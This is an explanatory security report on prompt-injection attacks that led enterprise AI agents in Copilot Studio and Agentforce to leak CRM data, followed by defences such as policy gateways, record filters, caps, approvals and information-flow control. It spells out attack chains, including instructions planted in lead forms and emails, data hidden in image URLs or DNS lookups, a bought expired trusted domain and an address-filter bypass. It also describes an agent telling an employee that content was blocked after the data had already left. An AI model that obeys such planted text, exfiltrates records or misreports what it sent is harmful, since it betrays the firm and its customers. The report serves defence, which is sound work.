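The closest published match to the retailer's agent is a customer service agent that the consulting firm McKinsey built in Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Microsoft showed the agent on its YouTube channel as an example of what Copilot Studio could do. Researchers at the security company Zenity suspected the agent had a weakness, so they built a simplified replica and attacked that instead of McKinsey's own agent. *A Copilot Studio Story 2* (Sharbat, 2025) describes the attack.

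The agent passed customers' requests to the right employee and filled in missing details. It had a file listing which employees handled which accounts, a tool for reading customer records, and a tool for sending email. McKinsey had connected its version to several databases of customer information, while Zenity connected the replica to Salesforce through a tool for retrieving records. Any message that reached the inbox started a session.

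Zenity's researchers played a stranger who knew nothing about the agent and could only send it emails. The attack had three stages:

1. The stranger got the agent to email back the names of its knowledge files and a list of its tools.
2. Using one of those names, the stranger asked for the contents of the file on employees and their accounts. The agent sent all of it, about ten rows in the replica.
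3. The stranger asked for every Salesforce record of the "account" type, with all available details. The agent retrieved the records and emailed them to the stranger.

In the second and third stages, the stranger worded part of the email as a correction to the agent's instructions and told the agent where to send the answer. The agent would normally have forwarded the request to a colleague, but the model filled in the recipient's address for each message, so the stranger could replace it with an outside one. Nobody at the firm had to open, click or approve anything.

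In the third stage, the agent sent dozens of account records, as many as fit in one email, from a CRM connected for the test. This doesn't establish a leak of the company's entire CRM, which Sharbat's heading refers to, but a stranger could send more emails asking for other records. Sharbat estimates that an agent like this can leak about 100 rows of a file at a time, the same rate as in the retailer's 500-email extraction.

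A read-only role would not have prevented any of this. The attack changed no Salesforce records, so it needed only permission to read them and to send email, both of which the agent needed for its job. The role did not affect the first stage because the CRM does not protect an agent's tool list, which is part of the model's input.

Sharbat doesn't say whose account the Salesforce connection used. It can't have been the stranger's, because they had no Salesforce login and never signed in to anything. The session must therefore have run with a fixed account's permissions, and the stranger could use whatever that account could read. Limiting the agent to the permissions it shared with the requester would have stopped the third stage, but it would also have stopped lookups for genuine customers.

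Zenity reported the problem to Microsoft on 21 February 2025. Microsoft, which rated the flaw critical, confirmed the behaviour on 13 March, issued a fix on 24 April, and paid Zenity a bounty of $8,000. The original emails stopped working after the fix. Microsoft didn't explain how it worked, but Zenity's tests suggested that it was mainly a classifier that recognises injected prompts and keeps them from reaching the agent.

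Sharbat argues that such a filter isn't enough, because an attacker can rephrase the same request in countless ways, such as by translating it or hiding it behind a harmless topic. Zenity's emails also imitated instructions, which the classifier could recognise, but a stranger's polite question to the retailer about a customer's orders would contain no such imitation.

Sharbat advises builders to specify which addresses may trigger an agent. That could work for a firm with a few hundred business clients if its mail system also checks for forged senders. The retailer can't do this because new customers may write from addresses it has never seen.

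### ForcedLeak

In the other Salesforce cases, the stranger submitted text through a form and the agent read it later. Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature lets a firm put a form on its website for strangers to fill in, and saves each submission in the CRM as a lead.

Noma Security found that an outsider could plant instructions for Agentforce in the form's description field, an attack it named ForcedLeak. According to The Hacker News (2025), the instructions took effect only when an employee asked the agent an ordinary question about incoming leads. The agent then read the planted text, acted on both it and the employee's question, and searched the CRM for sensitive information about leads.

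The planted text led the agent to include an image in its answer, with the CRM data written into the image's web address. According to Salesforce Ben, a news site about Salesforce products, Noma had set up a server to record incoming requests and extract the data from them. Software that tries to load the image sends the full address to the server, so the data arrives even if no picture exists.

Salesforce allowed its pages to contact only the domains on a list, but one Salesforce-related domain on that list had expired. Noma bought it for $5, and the request then went to that domain, which Salesforce still trusted.

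Checking the requester's identity would not have helped, as with other planted text, because the employee had signed in properly. Restricting the agent to the employee's permissions would have helped little, since an employee who handles leads can usually see many leads.

Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged it three days later, according to Nudge Security's *ForcedLeak indirect prompt injection in Salesforce Agentforce* (2025). Particle's *Salesforce Patches 'ForcedLeak' in Agentforce After Researchers Expose AI-Driven Data Leak Risk* says that Salesforce regained control of the expired domain and was enforcing a list of trusted web addresses for Agentforce by 8 September. Noma published its findings on 25 September.

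The new control, called Trusted URLs, lets each customer's administrators decide which outside domains an agent may use. According to PromptArmor, Salesforce's web application removes any web address that isn't on the trusted list before displaying an agent's answer. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* told administrators to add every domain their agents needed or risk disrupting the service.

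These changes restrict where an answer can send data, but not which records the agent can search when it reads a stranger's lead. Around the same time, Salesforce began requiring a person to confirm two actions that update customers' contact details, which its *Security Advisories* present as a measure against prompt injection. This limits what an agent can change, but ForcedLeak only required the agent to read records.

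### ShareLeak and PipeLeak

In April 2026, Capsule Security published two more form-based attacks, one on Copilot Studio and one on Agentforce. CSO, a security news site, reports that both agents treated untrusted input as trusted instructions. The attacks could expose personal information, customer and lead records, and free-text notes about a firm's business.

ShareLeak affected Copilot Studio agents that process forms submitted through SharePoint, Microsoft's system for sharing files and lists. Microsoft rated the attack as requiring no account and no action by anyone other than the attacker, according to the ratings reproduced in STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026). The form submission itself could therefore probably start the session, as the email did in Zenity's replica. If so, the attacker was the requester, and there was no employee whose permissions could limit the agent.

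The same ratings list a high loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity. An attacker could read data but not change it, and a read-only role does not prevent that harm. Microsoft classed the flaw as critical, although it scored 7.5 out of 10 on the standard severity scale. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) lists it under command injection, an older kind of flaw in which software runs input as a command.

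Capsule reported ShareLeak on 24 November 2025 and Microsoft patched it on 15 January 2026, according to Claw Times, a small site that relays VentureBeat's reporting. MITRE's public entry, *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), appeared a week after the patch, almost three months before Capsule published its account.

Claw Times also reports that the patch did not fully prevent data from leaving, but nobody has confirmed this. Microsoft's ratings list an official fix, but a vendor's rating can't show whether the fix would withstand a differently worded attack. The site may also have misread its source, confusing an attack that got past Microsoft's defences during Capsule's original tests with one that still works after the patch.

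Like ForcedLeak, the PipeLeak attack on Agentforce began with a public lead form. The attacker's text reached the agent through a saved lead, so an employee probably started the session. CSO reports that the agent could email leads out in bulk. The URL controls Salesforce introduced after ForcedLeak don't cover this route, because an email needs a recipient, not an outside image or link.

Salesforce said the demonstrated problem was specific to how the agent was configured, but Capsule objected to that description. PipeLeak received no public vulnerability number, even though Capsule considered it critical.

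Both positions have some merit. The configuration matters, because an agent can email leads to an outsider only if somebody has given it access to leads and a tool for sending email. But it is ordinary for a sales agent to have both. Salesforce's response also weakens its argument. Claw Times quotes the company as saying that it had "remediated the specific scenario described", and reports that Salesforce now requires human confirmation by default when an agent acts by email. The company would have had little reason to change the default for everyone if only an unusual configuration had been at fault.

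An employee who sees a draft email containing hundreds of leads, addressed to a stranger, has a good chance of stopping it. But the retailer's agent answers inbound email with no employee in the session, so someone would have to approve every reply, including the 250 a day about parcels. Asking the sender to confirm would not help, because an attacker would approve their own request, as in BodySnatcher (CVE-2025-12420).

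### SalesBleed

On 24 September 2026, a year after ForcedLeak became public, Zenity published SalesBleed, another attack on Agentforce that started with a Web-to-Lead form. Antipov (2026) gives the fullest account of the dates and mechanism in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* ("One malicious lead against the whole CRM"), a Russian news report.

A stranger submitted a lead containing instructions. When an employee later asked Agentforce to process the lead, the agent followed the instructions and searched other records that the employee had permission to access. Zenity extracted company names, deal sizes and email addresses in this way. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, quotes Zenity's warning that an attacker could have requested "anything the subagent's Query Records tool can reach". In a typical deployment, this includes accounts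 and contacts.

The attack got around Trusted URLs, the control Salesforce had enforced after ForcedLeak. Antipov explains that the filter mishandled some domain endings and character sequences, so it failed to recognise some web addresses. The agent could put data from the leads and accounts tables into an image's address, and the employee's browser would send the data out when it tried to load the image.

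Poireault describes the route slightly differently, as exfiltration through the domain name system (DNS), which computers use to find the server for a domain name. An attacker who controls a domain can receive data this way without serving a web page. If the agent puts a company's name into the first part of a web address on that domain, the browser must look up the address before loading anything, and the lookup passes the name to the attacker's server. The two accounts are compatible, because loading an image from a new address normally begins with a lookup.

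Agentforce could also show the employee a message that security policies had blocked the content, even though the request had already been sent. The employee would then reasonably conclude that the protection had worked and have no reason to report a leak.

Zenity found two further problems when Agentforce operates in Slack. Slack automatically fetches links to show previews, so a link containing CRM data could send that data to an attacker's server as soon as it appeared in a message. Agentforce could also reply in Slack threads without asking for confirmation or clearly showing who had prompted the message. A stranger's lead could therefore cause the firm's own agent to post phishing messages, which colleagues would have more reason to trust than an outside email.

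The malicious lead stayed in the CRM, so its instructions had another chance to work each time someone asked the agent about it. A stranger who plants text can't choose when the agent will read it, but repeated readings partly make up for this because the text doesn't have to work the first time.

SalesBleed worked only if an employee asked about the lead, but press reports call it a "zero-click" attack because the employee didn't have to click on anything malicious. Zenity's earlier attack on Copilot Studio didn't require any action by an employee, so the attacker could try it at any hour and see the result within seconds.

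Zenity told Salesforce about the problems on 1 June. Poireault says Salesforce fully fixed the web address filter on 18 August, while Antipov says the fix was confirmed on 19 August, so both dates may be right. According to Antipov, a check on 20 August found that Slack messages now showed the correct source, and Zenity had confirmed the fix for the whole chain by 21 September. Risky actions in Slack now require the user's confirmation by default.

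### What the fixes changed

The table compares the five demonstrations. The last column counts the days from the finder's report to the vendor's main fix.

| Case | Who started the session | What the agent could read | How data left | Reported change | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Studio replica | The stranger, by email | A staff file and Salesforce accounts | Email to an address the stranger chose | Apparently a filter for injected prompts | 62 |
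| ForcedLeak | An employee | Leads | Image request to an expired but trusted domain | Enforced list of trusted domains | 42 |
| ShareLeak | Probably the stranger, by form | Customer and business data | Transfer to a destination the attacker controlled | Official fix | 52 |
| PipeLeak | Probably an employee | Leads, in bulk | Email | Confirmation by default for email actions | Not known |
| SalesBleed | An employee | Leads, accounts and other records | Image request and Slack preview | Corrected filter, plus confirmation in Slack | 78 |

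None of the changes that the vendors or finders described reduced the number of records an agent could read. Microsoft's first fix appears to have filtered the incoming text. Salesforce restricted where answers could send data and required a person to approve some messages. Microsoft's fix for ShareLeak is harder to classify because listings such as Tenable's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) don't describe it.

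The three Agentforce cases show what happens when fixes leave the agent's access unchanged. All three began with a public lead form and led to an agent reading CRM data for a stranger. In ForcedLeak, the data left through a trusted domain. After Salesforce tightened the list of domains, PipeLeak used email. SalesBleed then used images again, with a web address that got past the filter, and also used Slack. Each fix probably stopped its target attack, but the next researchers only had to find another outbound channel.

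Zenity traces this use of image requests to June 2023, when the researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing. In June 2025, Aim Labs published EchoLeak, in which a crafted email led Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office workers, to leak data. On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) reported three more attack chains that use emails to steal data from Copilot without the user clicking anything. Simonovich's employer, Cato Networks, sells security for agents.

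Vendors have good reasons to work on outbound channels. Salesforce can correct a web address filter for all its customers, but it doesn't know which records each customer's agent needs. If it removed every sales agent's access to accounts, it would break many that were working as intended. The customer assigns the role, so the customer has to narrow it. Closing a channel also blocks any planted text that depends on it, however it is worded, while a prompt filter may miss some wordings.

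A narrower role would have reduced the damage in some of these cases. To match each customer with the right employee, Zenity's replica needed only the customer's name and perhaps an account number, but it sent out account records with all their available details. If the agent's role had hidden the other fields, the stranger would have received only a list of customers, a smaller but still serious leak.

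Narrowing the role's permissions is harder for an employee's assistant. Summarising one new lead doesn't require the deal sizes of other companies, but the same employee may ask about those deals ten minutes later. A fixed role has to cover both requests, and it can't adjust for the first one, when the agent is reading text from somebody the firm doesn't know.

The time each fix took is another reason for customers to limit roles themselves. Where both dates are known, the vendors took between 42 and 78 days, and SalesBleed took 112 days from the report to confirmation of the whole fix. The finders normally kept the details private during that time, so customers had no specific warning to act on. An agent whose account could read only a few fields would have exposed less data in the meantime, even through a flaw its owner didn't know about.

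Unlike BodySnatcher, none of these attacks gave the stranger an account or a new role, so a firm that looked for unexpected administrators or changed permissions would have found nothing.

### Whether attackers have used these methods

Microsoft marked the ShareLeak flaw as not exploited, and Exploit Intel shows that CISA also recorded no exploitation. CISA did judge that an attacker could automate exploitation. Forecasts of the chance of exploitation within 30 days range from about 0.1% in Tenable's listing to 1.4% in STAR Labs' copy.

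OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, nevertheless states that the April 2026 vulnerabilities "were exploited in practice". This is weak evidence because the entry labels its summary as AI-generated and describes only Capsule's discoveries and the vendors' patches. That claim may refer to the researchers' demonstrations.

It is less certain whether anyone exploited ForcedLeak. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* says that attackers "could have" used the method, and notes that Noma had recently raised $100 million for its own agent security product. Salesforce declined to say whether anyone had abused the flaw, according to a Register article reposted by updategamers (2025). Sharbat, Antipov and Poireault report no thefts that used the Copilot Studio or SalesBleed methods.

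The lack of known victims is only modestly reassuring, because these attacks are hard to notice. With an image request, the data leaves from the employee's browser, so the CRM's log may not show the transfer. With Zenity's replica, the mail system would have kept a copy of the outgoing message, but someone would have had to check where it was sent.

Forms leave better evidence, since the planted text stays in the CRM until somebody deletes it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* advised firms that use Web-to-Lead to search their existing leads for submissions containing unusual instructions. This search can reveal both failed and successful attempts. Deleting the planted text also removes instructions that a later flaw might make dangerous, since text planted before a fix can still be there when an agent gains a new tool.

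## Fixed limits on the tools an unverified session can use

The retailer can decide in advance what any stranger's session may access, even though it can't predict how the next stranger will word an email. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* advises firms to treat the language model as an untrusted actor and to put the limits outside it. The limits belong in the software that runs the model's tool calls, because the model can affect other systems only through that software.

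### A rule in front of the tools

Amazon's product for such checks, AgentCore Policy, has been available for production use since March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A gateway between the agent and its tools checks each call against the firm's rules and blocks any call that no rule permits. The gateway can check only the calls that pass through it, so the retailer must make sure the agent has no other way to reach the CRM.

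Firms can write the rules in Cedar, an open-source policy language. Each rule permits or forbids a combination of principal (who is calling), action (which tool) and resource (which gateway), and can add conditions. The retailer might use this rule for a tool that takes a customer ID and lists that customer's orders:

```
permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Orders___list_orders",
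  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"retailer-gateway"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("customer_id") &&
  context.input.customer_id == principal.getTag("customer_id")
};
```

The tag comes from the token that the customer's sign-in produced. The input is whatever the model filled in for this call.

Suppose Ana has signed in and asks where her order is. The model calls the tool with Ana's ID, which matches the ID in her token, so the gateway allows the call. She then asks about Ben's order, and the model fills in Ben's ID. The IDs differ and no other rule permits the call, so the gateway refuses it before the tool runs. If a stranger emails instead, the application has only a token in the agent's own name. That token has no customer ID, so the gateway refuses every order lookup. A matching "forbid" rule would override any "permit", according to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*.

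AWS tested a similar rule on an agent for a clinic in *Secure AI agents with Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a post republished by HKU SPACE, a Hong Kong college. A signed-in adult could get their own record, but the gateway refused their request for a child's record. The agent's code and model were the same both times. If the adult was the child's parent, the refusal would have blocked a legitimate request.

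The gateway also removes tools from the agent's list if the rules would always block them, so a stranger's session should not include the order tool.

AWS's software can mathematically check rules for some mistakes, such as a rule that never permits anything because it requires a customer to be in two tiers at once. It can also compare two versions of a rule. In one of AWS's examples, an edit adds a condition to an exception, which looks stricter but allows orders that the old rule blocked. Comparing versions could help a firm notice when an agent's permissions are growing.

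However, the software can't determine what the firm meant. AWS's documentation, for example, describes a refund limit of "$500 or less" but implements it with a rule that allows only amounts below $500. The rule is valid, but it refuses a refund of exactly $500.

### Who may start a session

The earliest limit applies before the model reads anything. In ServiceNow, for example, an agent's default access control list admits only people with named roles. Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents’ data access, even when manipulated* describes a design in which AWS's software checks the user's token and can reject the request before it reaches the agent. A rejected requester cannot ask the agent for data or attempt a prompt injection.

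Limiting who can start a session has no effect once the session starts. Suppose the retailer accepts emails only from its 50,000 customers' addresses. A stranger with an unlisted address can't start a session, but a customer can still ask for everyone's records, and so can anyone who forges a customer's address. The list also doesn't protect against text planted in a form that an employee's agent reads later.

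Restricting the channel is more reliable than listing senders. The retailer could accept order questions only through a chat window on its signed-in account pages and stop emails from starting any session with CRM access. The login would then identify the requester, so the retailer wouldn't have to trust an email's sender line.

### A smaller role for strangers

The retailer could instead keep the inbox open but run unverified sessions under a separate account with a more limited role. This follows Salesforce's recommendation to separate public actions from private ones. The account might be able to read help articles and create support tickets, but not read customer or order records. AWS gives examples of Cedar rules that allow a tool to be used only when the caller's token includes a certain role, so one gateway could serve both strangers and employees.

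With this limit, a stranger cannot obtain customer records, no matter how many emails they send. The application has to choose the account before the model runs. If the model can hand a difficult question to a more powerful agent, a stranger may be able to persuade it to do so.

Even with a small role, the stranger can plant text in a ticket for an employee's agent to read, or try to get the public agent to write something embarrassing in the retailer's name. The role also prevents the agent from telling customers where their orders are, which is what the retailer built it to do.

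### One customer's records, sent to one address

A record filter lets the agent answer that question without access to the whole CRM. The filter takes its value from the verified identity, not from the model. In AWS's example for employees, code that runs automatically at sign-in copies the employee's department into the token. The database can then return only records for that department.

How much a filter restricts access depends on the attribute it uses. Filtering by department may still leave thousands of records available, while filtering by customer ID limits the retailer's session to one customer's records. The Cedar rule above applies this limit at the gateway, and a filter inside the CRM would also apply it to calls that bypass the gateway. Neither protects that customer's records from an impostor who has passed the identity check.

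The retailer can also allow replies containing private data to go only to the address on file. The email tool would accept a customer ID instead of an address, and ordinary software would look up the address. This would have kept the data out of the stranger's mailbox in Zenity's attack on the Copilot Studio replica.

A fixed recipient isn't enough by itself. Anyone could become a customer by buying a pair of socks and then ask for 100 other customers' details, and the agent would send the details to an address that is on file.

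The two limits work much better together when the same customer ID controls both. If someone emails claiming to be Ana, the application can restrict the session to Ana's records and send any private answer to Ana's address. An impostor would receive nothing, and Ana would get an email about her own order. The retailer can therefore answer some questions without verifying the sender.

This arrangement still fails if someone else can read Ana's mailbox. A stranger could also annoy her by asking about her order 50 times, so the retailer should limit how many of these emails it sends. The agent also must not be able to change the email address on file, or a stranger could have the agent replace it with their own and then ask about the order.

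### Caps on records and calls

A cap limits the damage when another control fails. Standard Cedar evaluates only the current request, so it can't count earlier ones. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports that AWS has released Dogwood, an open-source language whose rules can depend on the agent's earlier actions. Existing Cedar rules also work in Dogwood.

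AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* includes a rule that allows three money transfers within five minutes and refuses the fourth. Another rule adds up the amounts and refuses a transfer that would bring the total to a set limit. If the retailer caps the number of calls, it also needs to cap the records each call returns, because one search might return 100 customers.

AWS warns that a determined caller can evade these caps. The caller supplies the session ID, and each new session restarts the count at zero. A stranger emailing the retailer doesn't choose the ID but can also restart the count by sending another email. The window can't exceed 24 hours, according to AWS's *Temporal policies*.

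A cap of one record per session would only slow the extraction. At one email a minute, copying all 50,000 records would take about 35 days.

To stop the slower leak, the retailer has to count lookups across sessions, for example inside the order tool. Suppose it allows 500 lookups a day in total, twice the normal number. Copying the database would then take at least 100 days, which gives staff time to notice. But a stranger could use up the allowance each morning and prevent the agent from answering genuine customers for the rest of the day.

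### Allowed outbound addresses

An outbound allowlist names the web domains a session may send requests to. The retailer might allow its own site and two couriers' tracking pages. This blocks the usual trick of sending data out in the address of an image on an attacker's server. It works only if the firm still controls every domain on the list and the filter parses addresses correctly, and both conditions have failed in Agentforce.

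Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a stricter limit for an imaginary travel assistant. The assistant may open web addresses that a trusted source has returned, but not ones it has constructed itself, so it can't leak a customer's name by hiding it in an address.

At the retailer, neither version reduces the number of records a stranger can obtain, because the data can leave in the text of an ordinary reply. The retailer needs the allowlist for data that would otherwise leave by another route, such as an image in an employee's browser.

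### Approval by a person

Many products can pause an agent until a person approves the next step. ServiceNow calls this supervised mode, and administrators set it for each tool.

An approval protects the retailer only if it comes from an employee who is allowed to see the data and decide whether to release it. The employee should approve on a separate screen that requires a login. An approval typed into the conversation proves little, since the requester may have typed it, as in BodySnatcher. The system should also tie each approval to one exact message and recipient, so that the agent can't get approval for a harmless draft and then send something else.

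AWS's temporal rules can make an approval valid for a single use. They can also require two approvals, but AWS notes that the rules count events rather than people, so the same employee might have given both.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends showing the reviewer the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination. It also points out that if the agent has already read sensitive records, they could still leak by another permitted route, whether the reviewer approves or refuses the message.

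People may not look closely even when they have good information. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who used the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

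Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most approval requests with an automated classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also working in a test environment, where a mistake would have no consequences for them. Outside the study, users approved 97% of permission requests, most of which were probably harmless, but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. Although people may reject a plan simply because they would do the work differently, the gap suggests that they consider a few substantial decisions more carefully than a stream of small ones.

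The retailer's employees would face a stream of about 250 replies a day. Suppose a stranger requests 100 records per email, the reviewer catches each bad reply with probability p, and the first catch ends the attack. The average number of records that leave beforehand is:

100 × (1 − p) ÷ p

At 13.6% this gives about 640 records, and at 5% it gives 1,900. A real reviewer might do better, because an email listing 100 customers is probably easier to spot than a dangerous command. But one customer's address in an otherwise normal reply would be harder. Approval is more useful for rare actions, such as a large refund, than for every answer about a parcel.

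### Records exposed under each limit

The table applies each limit separately to the original agent, which can return up to 100 records per reply. It counts the records a requester could obtain by starting sessions and leaves out planted text.

| Limit used alone | Records exposed |
|---|---|
| None | 50,000, in 500 emails |
| List of customers' addresses | None to an unlisted sender; 50,000 to a customer or someone who can pose as one |
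| Smaller role for strangers | None |
| Record filter | None before verification; one customer's records afterwards |
| Fixed recipient | None to someone with no address on file; 50,000 to a customer |
| One record per session | 50,000, over about 35 days at one email a minute |
| 500 records a day across all sessions | 50,000, over at least 100 days |
| Allowed web addresses | 50,000, in 500 emails |
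| Approval of every reply | About 640 to 1,900 before the first refusal, at the rates in Anthropic's study |

The smaller role and the record filter reduce what the agent can read, so they still work if a stranger finds a new way to get data out. The retailer should start with those two and send private answers only to the address on file. Caps and allowlists limit the harm from a mistake in the filter.

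### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta published its Rule of Two in October 2025 to help developers choose between limits like these. The rule concerns three properties of a session:

- [A] the agent can process untrustworthy inputs
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally

Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says a session should have at most two of these three properties. An agent that needs all three in one session should not run autonomously. A person must approve its actions, or the developer must provide another reliable check.

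The rule builds on Willison's "lethal trifecta", and McKerchar's *Inside the lethal trifecta* describes the rule as a generalisation of it. Property C includes changing state, so the rule also covers damage that involves no theft.

The retailer's original agent has all three properties. To remove A, the retailer could accept messages only from trusted senders. The smaller role removes B. To remove C, Meta suggests letting the agent send new emails only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

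Evoke Security (2025), a security vendor, objects that removing a property limits what the agent can do, and that human checks shift the burden to users, who tend to fail at them. Anthropic's study partly supports the second objection. Meta acknowledges that a user may blindly confirm a warning, and that the rule is a poor fit for background processes in which human approval is disruptive or ineffective. An agent that answers an inbox all day is one such process.

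The rule also addresses only prompt injection. If Ana simply asks for Ben's order, an agent that emails only trusted recipients might send it to her. Meta says the rule supplements least privilege and does not replace it. Like Willison's test, the rule doesn't account for how many records the agent can read, so a developer who relied on it alone could miss the benefit of a record filter.

An agent with no private data can still do harm. If it reads strangers' messages and can email anyone, a stranger might use it to send phishing messages from the retailer's address. Meta lists spam among the risks the rule doesn't cover.

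### Legitimate requests that the limits refuse

Every limit that stops an impostor also stops some honest people whom the software can't distinguish from one. A gift recipient may want to know when the gift will arrive, but the order belongs to the buyer. A customer who has lost access to an old mailbox can't receive a code or a reply there. An accountant may need a client's invoices, and a new customer may write from an address the retailer has never seen.

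The smaller role is the most restrictive because it excludes every private action. For example, the retailer's public agent could explain how to return a parcel but couldn't arrange the return.

A fixed recipient is less of a burden, because most customers can still read the mailbox they used when ordering. The gift recipient would get no answer, though the buyer could ask and pass it on. For customers who can no longer read that mailbox, the retailer needs employees who can check identity in some other way. If one in ten of its 250 daily emails came from these customers, employees would have to answer 25 a day. Impostors would also target those employees, who would need their own rules about what counts as proof.

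Refusals can eventually weaken the limits, because, as OpenAI warns, controls that obstruct legitimate work push people towards less governed alternatives. A sales team that keeps hearing complaints about refusals might build a second agent with its own CRM connection, outside the gateway.

AgentCore lets a firm run its rules in a mode that records decisions without enforcing them. The retailer could use this mode for two weeks and check how many of the recorded refusals involved genuine customers. The rules would not block any requests during that time, so the trial should use test data or past requests rather than an agent that already answers strangers from the live CRM.

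## Permissions that shrink as a session takes in untrusted content

In ForcedLeak and SalesBleed, the agent's permissions stayed the same after it read a lead submitted by a stranger, so text planted in the lead could make it search other records. An alternative is to make the agent's permissions depend on everything that has influenced the session so far. The agent starts with all the permissions its role provides. When it reads text from a source, it loses permission for any action that source shouldn't be able to cause.

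### From programs to agents

Biba's low-water-mark rule of 1977 came from work on US military computers. It gives every program and every file an integrity level. A file's level reflects how much harm tampering with it could do, and a program's level reflects how far the military trusts its user not to tamper. When a program reads a file, the program's level drops to the lower of the two:

level after reading = min(level before reading, level of the file)

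The program may then change only files at or below its new level. Biba proved that under this rule, information from a low-level file can't reach a higher-level one, no matter how many programs pass it along.

*Access Control based on Execution History* (Abadi and Fournet, 2003) applied a similar idea to software assembled from trusted and untrusted parts. Systems such as Java used stack inspection, which allows an action only if every routine in the current chain of calls has permission for it. This protects a trusted library from an untrusted caller, but it ignores code that has already finished. Suppose a trusted library calls an untrusted routine, which changes a stored file name and ends. If the library then deletes the file with that name, stack inspection allows the deletion because the untrusted routine is no longer in the chain.

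Abadi and Fournet's system instead keeps a record of current rights. Whenever a piece of code runs, the system removes from the record any right that code lacks. After the untrusted routine has run, the library can't delete files unless it explicitly restores its right to do so, and no code can restore more than its own rights.

Text in an agent's session is like the finished routine, because it remains in the model's input after the tool call that fetched it is over. Let P(0) be the permissions at the start, such as those the agent and the requester share. Let s₁, …, sₜ be the sources the agent has read so far, and let A(s) be the operations that text from source s may cause. (Earlier formulas used A alone for the permissions of the agent's account.) The agent's current permissions are:

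P(t) = P(0) ∩ A(s₁) ∩ … ∩ A(sₜ)

Reading another source can remove permissions but never add any. Banerjee and Naumann describe the same property in Abadi and Fournet's system, where running a piece of code never adds permissions.

### Checking who will see the data

The retailer's agent has to answer strangers, so A(stranger) must include sending a reply. That permission doesn't determine what the reply may contain, so the system also needs a recipient check.

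Systems that make both checks attach two labels to data. An integrity label records whether the data came from a trusted source, and a confidentiality label records who may read it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use a set of permitted readers as the confidentiality label, which makes it a case of Denning's lattice. If the agent combines texts x and y, the readers of the result are:

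readers(x and y combined) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

The agent may send a text only if every recipient belongs to its set of readers.

The recipient check limits the damage from prompt injection by blocking forbidden transfers of data. Costa and colleagues point out that it doesn't prevent injection, because planted text can still influence which tool the agent calls. It also can't stop a deletion, so the system still needs P(t).

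### The retailer's two sessions

Suppose a stranger emails the retailer and asks about Ana's order. P(0) lets the agent search all customer records, read orders and send email. The retailer allows a stranger's message to cause the agent only to read a help article, look up one order by its number, or send one email. P(1) therefore excludes searching customer records.

The agent can still open Ana's order, whose permitted readers are Ana and the retailer's staff. The recipient check blocks a reply to the stranger's address but allows an email to Ana's address on file.

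In the second session, an employee asks about three current deals and then about a new lead. The lead contains a stranger's planted instructions.

| Event | Sources so far | What the checks do |
|---|---|---|
| The employee asks about three deals | Employee | The agent may search leads, accounts and deals, send email and answer the employee |
| The agent opens the new lead | Employee and stranger | The agent may now only read that lead and answer the employee |
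| Planted text leads the agent to search other accounts | Employee and stranger | P(t) no longer includes the search, so the system refuses it |
| Planted text leads the agent to put the three deals in an image's web address | Employee and stranger | The owner of the web address may not read the deals, so the system removes the image |

The recipient check is necessary at the last step because the agent read the deals before it opened the lead, and losing a permission doesn't remove data already in the session. The check has to cover the finished answer, which contains the image, as well as tool calls.

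These two checks would have stopped the searches and image requests in ForcedLeak and SalesBleed if the firm had labelled leads from its web form as untrusted. But if the employee then asks about a fourth deal, the agent can't look it up in the same session, so the employee has to start another.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, avoids much of this loss of permissions by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. It uses the "dual LLM" pattern that Willison proposed in 2023. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later paper that combines CaMeL with temporal logic, describes how it works:

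1. A privileged model reads only the user's trusted request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When a step requires understanding untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model, which can extract a value but can't call tools.
4. The interpreter stores each value with labels for its sources and permitted readers.
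5. Before each tool call, a policy written in Python examines the arguments and their labels and returns "allow" or "deny".

If an employee asks the agent to send Ana her order status, the privileged model writes the plan before the agent opens the order, so text planted in the order's notes can't add a step that emails a stranger.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all prompt injections and completed a comparable share of tasks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with planted instructions. The developers of Progent, a competing system, say that CaMeL reduces task completion and requires changes to the agent's internal design. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which applies CaMeL to groups of agents, predicts that the loss in task completion will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

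Ji and colleagues showed that an attacker can misdirect the agent without changing its fixed plan. In their smart-home test, the owner asked the agent to let in a daughter whose ID was in a recent message. CaMeL correctly planned to read the message and then grant access. But an attacker had added text to the message claiming that the guest had a different ID. The quarantined model extracted that ID, and the agent granted access to the wrong person.

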